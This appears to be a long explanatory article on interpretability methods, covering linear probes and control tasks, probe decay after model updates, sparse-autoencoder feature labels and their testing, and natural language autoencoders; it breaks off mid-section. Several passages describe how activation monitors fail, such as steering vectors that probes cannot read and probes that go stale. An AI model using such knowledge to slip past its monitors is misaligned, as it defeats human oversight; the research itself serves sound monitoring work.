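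UMAP, a method from 2018, starts from a network of links between each point and its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. Much the same cautions apply to it. Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman found in 2021 that its widely believed advantage over t-SNE in preserving the large-scale arrangement came largely from how the two programs place the dots at the start.

So these displays need a decoding key, and plots that look alike need different ones. People can work out the key from the plotting algorithm without knowing anything about the network. They can then use it to interpret the dots in terms of distances between embeddings, but not to learn what the embeddings represent. For activations, researchers usually investigate that with a probe.

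### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry the difference between nouns and other words. She takes sentences in which linguists have labelled every word and runs them through the model without changing it. At one layer, she saves the activation *h* for each word. On most of these she fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, so that

p(noun) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

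is high for nouns and low for other words. She then measures the accuracy on the words she set aside. The formula is the one Rao and colleagues used for protein contacts, with an activation in place of the attention weights.

If activations had only two numbers, with nouns near (1, 0) and other words near (−1, 0), the fit might give *w* = (2, 0) and *b* = 0. A typical noun would then have *w* · *h* = 2, which gives an 88 per cent probability of being a noun, and a typical other word would have *w* · *h* = −2, which gives 12 per cent. The probe's output depends only on how far *h* lies along the direction of *w*, so changes at right angles to *w* have no effect.

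High accuracy has at least two explanations. The activations may separate nouns from other words, or they may only identify the word, and the probe has memorised from the labels that "table" and "river" are nouns. In the second case, a dictionary would do as well, and the researcher would have learned little about how the model treats parts of speech.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, in about the same proportions as the real parts of speech. If "river" is assigned tag 12, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

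They tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe scored 97.2 on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo had learned parts of speech. Even the linear probe could memorise a good deal. Dropout, then the most popular way of keeping probes simple, didn't reliably widen the gap between the two scores, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

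Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both kinds of tag.

A probe's score on random tags depends on the activations it receives as well as on the probe itself. If only the probe could learn the tags, its score would be the same whatever activations it received. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2 and a copy of GPT-2 whose weights they had randomized. The linear probe's score on random tags fell from 49 per cent with the trained model to 36 per cent with the randomized one, and a small network's score fell from 70 to 46. Their own method, which places trained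 vectors in front of the text and has GPT-2 itself produce the tag, fell from 74 to 8.

Selectivity is therefore lower for activations that make words easy to identify, even if they also separate nouns from verbs very well. This makes it a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but less fair for comparing two layers or two models. Li and colleagues' method had the lowest selectivity of the three, although on real tags with the random model it scored 13 per cent, about the same as always guessing the most common tag. Researchers still use selectivity, often together with a test on a randomly reset model.

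Random tags don't help when the two groups of examples differ in some unintended way. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text during training. In one widely used test, the texts the model had seen were older than the ones it hadn't, so the groups differed in topic and style, and other researchers could tell them apart without using the model. On that test, a probe ranked a seen text above an unseen one 69.8 per cent of the time. When both groups came from the same dataset and the seen texts had appeared in training once or twice, the figures were 54.0 and 51.9 per cent, with 50 per cent expected by chance.

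### From decodable to used

Even if the controls all come out well and the activations do separate nouns from other words, the network may not use the difference. *Probing Classifiers* describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a chosen property was always the same, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the activations. A network that combines words to do one task will also preserve a lot of other information about them.

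Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brain scans. A scanner records a pattern of activity while someone looks at a face or a house, and a trained classifier guesses from the pattern which it was. Researchers often treat successful decoding as strong evidence that the pattern represents the decoded information, a principle that Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein named the "decoder's dictum" in *Decoding the Brain* (2019). A common defence of the principle is that a linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, roughly as a neuron does, so other parts of the brain could read whatever the classifier can.

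Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reply that this shows at most what the brain could read, while the dictum needs evidence about what it does read. In a 2007 study, for example, Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher could decode an object's category from both early visual areas and a later area involved in recognising objects, but only the later area's patterns were related to whether people answered correctly.

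Failure to decode is also hard to interpret. Julien Dubois and colleagues reported in 2015 that they couldn't decode face identity from scans of a region in monkeys' brains, although recordings from single neurons in the same region contained that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein want researchers to keep using decoding but connect it to behaviour, for instance by checking whether people are quicker to categorise pictures that evoke brain activity patterns further from the classifier's boundary.

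The criticism largely applies to machine learning too, because the usual argument for linear maps relies on the same defence. But researchers can intervene on a network far more precisely than on a brain. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used probes to find the directions that carry a property such as part of speech, deleted those directions from the activations, and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not predict how much deleting that property worsened the predictions.

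Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compare the two over the course of training. At 19 stages in the training of two Pythia models they fitted probes for 12 properties. They then took the gradient of the model's prediction error, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the error most, and measured how much of it lies along the probe's directions:

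share = (squared length of the part along the probe's directions) / (squared length of the whole gradient)

If a probe reads 16 directions out of 2,000, chance alone would give a share of 0.8 per cent. A much larger share means the model's predictions are unusually sensitive to these directions. Wang and colleagues also subtract the result from a probe trained on random tags.

In the larger model, the sensitivity for parts of speech peaked early in training and then declined, though it stayed above the control. For several properties, sensitivity peaked and declined while the probe's score rose and levelled off. For most properties, sensitivity first peaked at or before the steepest rise in the probe's score. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so this isn't a full test of whether the model uses the probe's directions. It does show that the role of those directions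 can change while the probe's score stays steady.

### Steering without a readable answer

Conversely, a vector sometimes controls a model even though decoders recover nothing from it. Researchers make a function vector by averaging a model's activations over prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. When they add this vector to the activation for a new prompt without examples, the model often performs the task.

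Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made such vectors for 12 tasks in each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving 72 cases. Nadaf then tested whether a decoder could find the right answer in the same models' activations without the added vector. The first decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, converting an activation into next-token scores, to earlier layers. Because the lens has no trained parameters of its own, it can't have memorised anything. Nadaf counted a case as decodable if, at some layer, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10 per cent of the examples.

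In 10 of the 72 cases, steering worked and the logit lens failed. The clearest case was naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at the fourth of 32 layers gave up to 88 per cent correct answers, while the lens found the capital in at most 6 per cent of examples. In three other cases, the lens found the answer but steering failed. Nadaf next trained a small network as a probe, with a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked. For the first letter of a word in one Gemma model, the probe had the right letter among its top ten guesses 91 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the control.

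Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them concern the colour of an object, and there are so few common colours that ten guesses nearly always include the right one. The control did at least as well as the probe, so the test couldn't have detected the answer in those three cases even if it was there, which leaves two cases.

The scoring may also account for some of the gap. The model's answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few tokens of its output, but the lens was scored only on whether it found the answer's first token in the next position. With the vector added, the model got most of the capitals right, but the lens found the capital in no more than 8 per cent of examples at any layer, including the last, where it should give the model's own next-token scores.

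More importantly, all the decoders were meant to read out the answer, such as "Paris", and none was trained to recognise the task. When Nadaf put the function vectors through the model's last step, they mostly produced unrelated tokens, which fits the proposal that a function vector works as an instruction to find the capital, which the later layers carry out. A probe trained to tell the 12 tasks apart might well succeed. The experiment establishes only that a change to an activation can redirect the output without making the eventual answer readable at that layer, but this is still useful to anyone who monitors a model with probes.

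### Probes that go stale

A probe fits the model whose activations it was trained on, but companies change their models by training them further, adapting them to new uses, and compressing them to save money. In the example with two numbers, nouns lay near (1, 0) and other words near (−1, 0). Suppose further training rotates all the activations by 90 degrees, so that nouns now lie near (0, 1) and other words near (0, −1). The two groups are as far apart as before, but the old probe, with *w* = (2, 0), now computes w · h ≈ 0 for both and gives every word about a 50 per cent chance of being a noun.

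Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found this kind of decay in small transformers. Probes that had worked well fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three models tested. Probes also failed completely when moved between models that differed only in their random starting points.

The information was still there, and recovering it took no new labels. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and the new model and used about 7,000 pairs of activations to fit an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix *A* and adds a constant vector *c*:

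h(old) ≈ A · h(new) + c

The old probe then reads the translated activation. For the quarter turn, *A* would rotate everything back, which is equivalent to replacing *w* = (2, 0) with (0, 2). The map restored the probes' normal performance in all nine cases, six of which were moves between separately trained models. A map limited to rotations recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest also required stretching or skewing the space in about 16 to 64 directions. This kind of map is much more restricted than the unlimited alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to a network, and Dingeto fitted it without using information about the property. Its success is therefore good evidence that the new activations contained the property in nearly the same form as the old ones.

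Results for larger models are more mixed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to detect features such as harmful requests or personal information, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Duan scored each probe by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, and counted a fall of five points or more as a big drop. Storing the parameters with less precision caused a big drop in only 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, caused one in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were affected most. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

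*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The probes transferred even though the activations had rotated. This is possible because the score of a linear probe with two possible answers depends on only one direction out of thousands, so a rotation among the other directions doesn't affect it. How far the activations have moved is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular probe still works, and the probe has to be tested on the updated model.

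Information can also actually disappear. Dingeto gave a Pythia model with 160 million parameters an extra training objective that kept certain words decodable, then removed the objective and continued ordinary training. Dingeto trained new probes at every stage, so outdated probes can't explain the decline. Their accuracy at identifying one of 64 words fell from 99 per cent to 32 within 250 steps and to 17 within 2,000, close to the level of a model that never had the extra objective. An affine map could not have restored an old probe's accuracy, because the two together form a linear probe, and new linear probes had already failed. An auditor who has only the old probe would see its accuracy collapse whether the probe was outdated or the information was gone. To tell which had happened, she needs either the old model, to fit a map, or fresh labels, to train a new probe.

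## Feature labels: how they are given and tested

A probe tests for a property a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces tens of thousands or more unnamed features, and people who look up a feature usually rely on its label to interpret it.

### From a direction to a label

Most labels summarise the passages on which a feature is strongest. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 such passages for each feature and asked for a concise description, such as "math expressions". Instead of labelling features themselves, many users look them up on Neuronpedia, a public website with machine-written labels for features of open models.

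The passages that activate a feature most strongly aren't a fair sample of what it responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Gonçalo Paulo and co-authors, gives an example label for words about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. Suppose such a feature also responds, more weakly, to coaches and to large men in general. A labeller who sees only the 15 strongest passages can't know about these weaker responses.

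SAE training doesn't favour features that people can name, since it rewards only accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features. Researchers hope the best way to achieve both is to find the components from which the model itself builds its activations.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the true directions that make up activations, using artificial activations whose directions they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions out of a possible 3,200. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four kinds of SAE tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Real activations may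 have more or fewer directions relative to their size, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from mostly wrong directions.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a bound on a language model's prediction error using its SAE reconstructions, and treats whether individual features are interpretable as a separate question.

### Simulation, detection and hard negatives

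In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automatic test of labels and applied it to single neurons of GPT-2. In this test, which researchers call simulation, a language model receives the label and some text, but not the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron responds. The label scores well if the predicted strengths rise and fall with the real ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a version in which the model predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each text.

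Detection requires less detail. A language model only has to judge, from the label, which of several passages activate the feature. The passages should be new, so that a label can't score well just by describing the examples used to write it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long.

In a stricter variant called fuzzing, the passages contain marked words, and the judge decides whether they are the ones the label describes. In their prompt, Paulo and co-authors illustrate this for the football label by marking "tight end" in one sentence, and "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches. A label that gives only the general topic of the passages might do well at detection but would do worse at fuzzing.

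According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, choices in the testing pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores. Comparing scores from different studies is therefore risky.

The even split between active and inactive passages also makes labels look better than they are in use. Suppose a label fits 80 per cent of the contexts in which a feature is active and 20 per cent of those in which it isn't. On a balanced test, the judge gets 40 of the 50 active contexts right and 40 of the 50 inactive ones, for a score of 80 per cent. But many features are rare. If this one is active in one context out of 10,000, the same label does as follows:

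| | Active contexts that fit the label | Inactive contexts that fit the label | Share of fitting contexts that are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| A million ordinary contexts | 80 of 100 | 199,980 of 999,900 | 0.04% |

How much this matters depends on the direction of the inference. Inferring from an active feature that the text fits the label will be right 80 per cent of the time. The reverse inference, from a fitting text to an active feature, will be wrong 2,499 times out of 2,500. The label still raises the chance that the feature is active from one in 10,000 to one in 2,500, but it is far too broad. For the feature to be active in half of the contexts that fit the label, the label could fit only about 80 of the 999,900 inactive ones, or 0.008 per cent. A test with 50 inactive passages can't distinguish such a label from one that fits 1 per cent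 of inactive contexts, because either will usually pass without an error.

Researchers can make the test harder without making it much larger by using hard negatives, which are inactive passages that resemble the active ones. Random passages rarely mention football, so the labels "American football" and "the tight end position" would get about the same detection score. Inactive passages about quarterbacks would lower the score for "American football", because that label wrongly predicts that the feature is active on them.

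In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a feature's label by how the label was tested. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Correct predictions on unseen active and inactive examples give moderate support, and success with hard negatives and similar features gives stronger support. Because all of this evidence concerns inputs, it can show what kind of text activates the feature, which is a form of the information claim, but not what the feature does to the output.

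### Readable features from random parts

A high score for a label is less impressive if features that learned very little also get one. An SAE has two trained parts, an encoder that determines which features are active on a given activation and a decoder that holds the features' directions. Korznikov and colleagues fixed one part at a time at or near random values and trained the rest as usual. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, then labelled 200 features from each SAE and ran a balanced detection test.

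Labels for a fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average. Labels for an SAE whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88. The constrained SAE's features also looked sensible, including one for words expressing kindness and one for future events and deadlines.

Training could still change the "close to random" directions, because each only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That allows training to supply up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²), and in a space of 2,304 dimensions two unrelated directions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The encoder was also free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random instead, so that training could not change which patterns a feature responded to, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. What an SAE learns therefore does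 affect how readable its features are, but the average score hardly distinguishes an SAE with well-chosen directions from one whose directions stayed close to random. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

Thomas Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), they trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the feature labels scored about as well as those for SAEs trained on the activations of trained transformers. As with the random Pythia models, the likely reason is that the activations still vary with the input, so a feature can respond to a particular word or group of words, and a labeller can describe it correctly. A correct label therefore doesn't show that the model learned the concept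 in training or uses it.

Some tests pass this check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and attributes that people had already marked in pictures, such as a bird's striped belly. They looked for the features whose activity best matched each attribute. Because a sparse autoencoder may spread one concept over several features, they allowed a small group of features for each attribute and counted it as present when any feature in the group was active.

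A match of this kind can be accidental, for instance if most of the striped birds were photographed on water. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in only one attribute, such as whether the belly is solid or striped. A feature for stripes should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear. Of the measures they compared, only this test and their matching score reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

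The two measures also gave different results as dictionary size increased. Larger dictionaries matched the human annotations better, partly because a larger pool of features contains more chance matches, but their features tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their method can find only concepts that annotators thought to mark, and it still tests what the features respond to, not how they affect the model.

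### Labels that fail in other languages

A feature labelled "violent content" should respond to violent content in any language the model reads. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert either script into the other without loss. If a feature responds to a sentence in one script but not the other, the difference can't come from the sentence's meaning, grammar or choice of words.

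Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, along with rewordings that native speakers had checked. The model was Gemma-3-27B, and the labels came from Neuronpedia. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian rewording of it, and whose labels described content. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence:

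| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded (%) | Russian original (%) | Serbian, Latin (%) | Serbian, Cyrillic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not when the sentence was written in Serbian Cyrillic. Even rewording a sentence in English switched off 7 to 15 per cent of the features.

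The gaps between languages in this table are probably too large, and Karne describes them as upper bounds. Karne chose the features because they responded to English and Russian, which favours those two languages. Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active earlier in the Serbian sentence counts as a miss. Neither problem favours one Serbian script over the other. The miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times that for Latin letters in layer 53, and the two were nearly equal in layer 16.

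Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training. Serbian makes up about 0.2 per cent of web pages, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for Russian and over 40 per cent for English. Serbian websites also use Latin letters more than Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, though the experiment doesn't test it.

The labels had some basis, since many features do seem to follow meaning across languages to some extent. Of all the features active on either an English sentence or its Russian rewording, 39 per cent on average were active on both, compared with 13 per cent for unrelated sentences. But a reader can't tell from the label "Olympic athletes" where the feature stops working. An auditor who monitors a feature for violent content would need to test it in every language that matters.

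### One label for many features

A label can also be accurate and still not identify its feature, because other features may share it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the labels in a public collection of 722 features from two language models, which researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times.

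McCann expresses the ambiguity in bits, much as Lässig did for the meanings of neurons. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits equal the uncertainty in choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85).

These figures overstate the problem for someone who already knows where a feature is. The 101 features for plural nouns come from 18 places in the two models, and a researcher normally knows which model and layer she is looking at. But location doesn't always help, since ten features labeled "she" share one layer and component. The collection also isn't a random sample, and nearly all of its most common labels concern singular and plural, or subjects and verbs.

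In some of their notes, the labellers recorded differences that a label of about three words couldn't express. They described various features for plural nouns as active in algebra, in scientific contexts or in several languages. Of the 70 features with such notes, 39 have a note with a word like "mostly" or "sometimes".

Detection can't reveal when a label fails to distinguish a feature from similar ones. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, they get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. McCann proposes a test that compares each feature with its closest neighbours. The researcher pairs a passage that activates the feature but not the neighbour with one that does the reverse, and the judge uses the label to pick the passage that activates the feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right only about half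 the time. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, the test needs about 32 times as many comparisons as a single detection score. McCann hasn't yet run it.

McCann expects machine-written labels to be even less specific, but has no data on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested 2,000 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to see whether features with dissimilar directions had received similar machine-written labels. It reports that Neuronpedia tends to give such features broad descriptions, while the paper's own trained labeller tells them apart better. This suggests that some of the overlap between labels comes from the labelling method and not from the features.

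Shared labels can be harmless when a model represents the same thing in several places, as McCann grants. But a statement such as "the model uses the plural-noun feature to choose the verb" is then incomplete, because it doesn't specify which plural-noun feature.

### Whether a feature has one fixed meaning

Better labels would not help if the features weren't stable units of the network. McCann cites two 2025 studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Leask and colleagues, which found that nominally identical training procedures produce different sets of features. The language model is the same each time, so at least some of the differences must come from the SAE. A feature that appears in only one dictionary could still be a useful summary of the activations, but it is a poor candidate for a unit the model itself uses. Researchers now compare dictionaries to find features that recur,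 though Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone doesn't show that the label is right.

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. For example, a model might represent coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. The natural dictionary has six features, and a red circle activates two of them, "red" and "circle". An SAE with room for nine features can store each combination as its own feature, so a red circle activates only one. If the six directions have length one and are at right angles, the strengths of "red" and "circle" add up to 2, while the single feature "red circle" needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41. The standard training penalty on total strength therefore favours the nine combinations. "Red circle" would be an accurate label for one of them and would pass any detection test, even though the model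 handles colour and shape separately.

Researchers have found related problems in real dictionaries. In feature splitting, several features divide up what seems to be a single concept. In absorption, a specialised feature takes over cases from a general one. For example, a dictionary might contain a feature for birds that is inactive on "penguin" because a feature for penguins covers that case. The activation would still contain the information that a penguin is a bird, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the model lacks information about the labelled concept.

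Some features respond to several unrelated things, so some newer methods give each feature a list of descriptions instead of a single one.

Other features may have no meaning that a list of passages could reveal. For example, a program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter, which represents the number of repetitions so far, not anything in the program's input. If a language model has internal states like this, the passages that activate them most might look unrelated. A labeller who has to write something would then probably base the label on a coincidental similarity between the passages.

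### Revising labels and predicting effects

The best defence of labels is that they can be treated as provisional. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a label as a hypothesis about a feature's behaviour, and on that view a failed test is a reason to revise it. For example, "Olympic athletes" could become "Olympic athletes, less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic". Ma and colleagues made such revision systematic in 2025 by searching for passages that fit a label but don't activate its feature, then using these counterexamples to narrow the label.

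Revision of this kind improves the description of a feature's inputs, but to describe its effects, researchers have to look at the output side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) wrote labels that predict what a feature contributes to the text the model generates. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) read the effects from the model's weights, without example texts. They apply the model's final step to a feature's direction, much as the logit lens does to an activation. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so the feature should make such words more likely.

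Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models they examined had a coherent set of top tokens. This share depends on thresholds they chose after inspecting examples. Features that fail the test may still have other effects, such as changing which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, which a list of top tokens would not show.

Liu and Deng then tested their predictions by removing features. They took 100 coherent features from each of several layers in two models, removed each one on the passage that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of the feature's top token. For comparison, they also removed a feature of equal size that had failed the coherence test. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for coherent features and at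 most 0.13 for the others. Shifting a token's score by 0.8 changes its odds by more than a factor of two. These results support predictions about a feature's effects, which detection scores cannot do.

Another method tries to label a feature directly from its direction. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the direction to a language model's activations and train the model to write the label. (The same idea can be extended to whole activations, with longer descriptions.) Their largest model, trained on 48,000 examples from one layer, agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52 to 81 per cent of new features, depending on the test set. Neuronpedia's labels come, in the usual way, from the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and Meng and colleagues note that agreement with them doesn't establish that a label is correct. A model trained on such labels could also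 learn their mistakes.

A feature that is active whenever a model does something does not necessarily cause the model to do it, so the feature's effect on the output also needs testing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's answers. Removing the top feature hardly changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation much less.

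Guo and colleagues picked that example afterwards as an illustration, but they also tested many features in four combinations of model and SAE. They compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's score. Predictions from the model's gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, which uses only the association between activity and answers, had the right sign in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe did worse than chance probably in part because it takes activity only from the last position, so it predicts no change for features that are never active there.

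They also prove, more generally, that no amount of data on when a feature is active can settle what removing it will do. Running a model on ordinary texts shows only how it responds to the activations those texts produce, and adding or removing a feature can create an activation that no ordinary text produces. Two models could give identical outputs on every ordinary activation and still react in opposite ways to that change.

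Someone who does intervene has to take care to change only the feature. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so if a researcher replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, the output may change because of the reconstruction error. The remedy is to leave the original activation in place and subtract only the feature's contribution:

*h*(edited) = *h* − z₁d₁

Even a successful edit doesn't establish that the SAE has found the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues tested their handicapped SAEs on a task where the goal is to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing anything else about it, such as the language people speak there. A further round of training selects which features to transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris". On a combined measure of success, a fully trained SAE scored about 0.73 and one with completely random directions scored about 0.6. Apparently,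 choosing among tens of thousands of random directions is enough to approximate many of the required changes.

An edit that works by a route the network doesn't normally take is the hardest case for the claim that the network itself uses a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss such a counterexample from Makelov and co-authors. In a simplified version with two numbers, the activation is (1, 0) for plural nouns and (−1, 0) for singular ones, and the later layers ignore the first number. The second number is always 0 on ordinary text, but an edit that raised it would make the model say "are" instead of "is".

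A researcher finds the diagonal direction (1, 1) and labels it "plural". The label passes every detection test, because plural nouns always lie further along this diagonal than singular ones. She then takes a singular noun at (−1, 0) and moves it along the diagonal to (0, 1), which is as far along as a plural noun, and the model outputs "are". The label correctly predicts both the inputs and the effect of the intervention, yet the model never uses this direction to choose the verb on ordinary text.

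Among other checks, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using replacement values that occur naturally. If the researcher swaps in the whole activation from a real plural noun, (1, 0), the second number stays at 0 and the model still outputs "is". A real network might also output "is" because it stores whether the noun is singular or plural in a second place, so the researcher would have to look for other routes before concluding that the network doesn't use this activation.

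## Translating activations into text: shared and private codes

A feature label describes one direction in a dictionary, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a paragraph of English about a whole activation, without a dictionary or passages to summarise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. Anyone who knows English can read the description, but they can understand it without a further decoding key only if its words mean what they mean elsewhere.

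### From an activation to English and back

Researchers build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description, and an affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation *h*.

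Training tries to make these estimates as accurate as possible:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length one, so its original length plays no part. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.4 from their mean and 0.12 from their estimates, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.12/0.4 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

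The two networks learn together. Ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the original activations. The verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better estimates more likely.

If both networks start as plain copies of the model, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both networks a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use there to predict what comes next. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries were guesses. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After the warm start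 alone, the networks explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

During joint training, a penalty helps keep the verbalizer's output close to the style of these summaries. The penalty increases as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it gave just after the warm start.

These precautions matter because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the reconstruction objective doesn't require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the fraction of variance explained kept rising.

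### A signalling game that starts in English

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, analyses this training as a Lewis signalling game. The verbalizer corresponds to the sexton and the reconstructor to Revere, except that the reconstructor has to reproduce a vector instead of choosing between two warnings. Any text that leads to a good estimate of the vector scores well.

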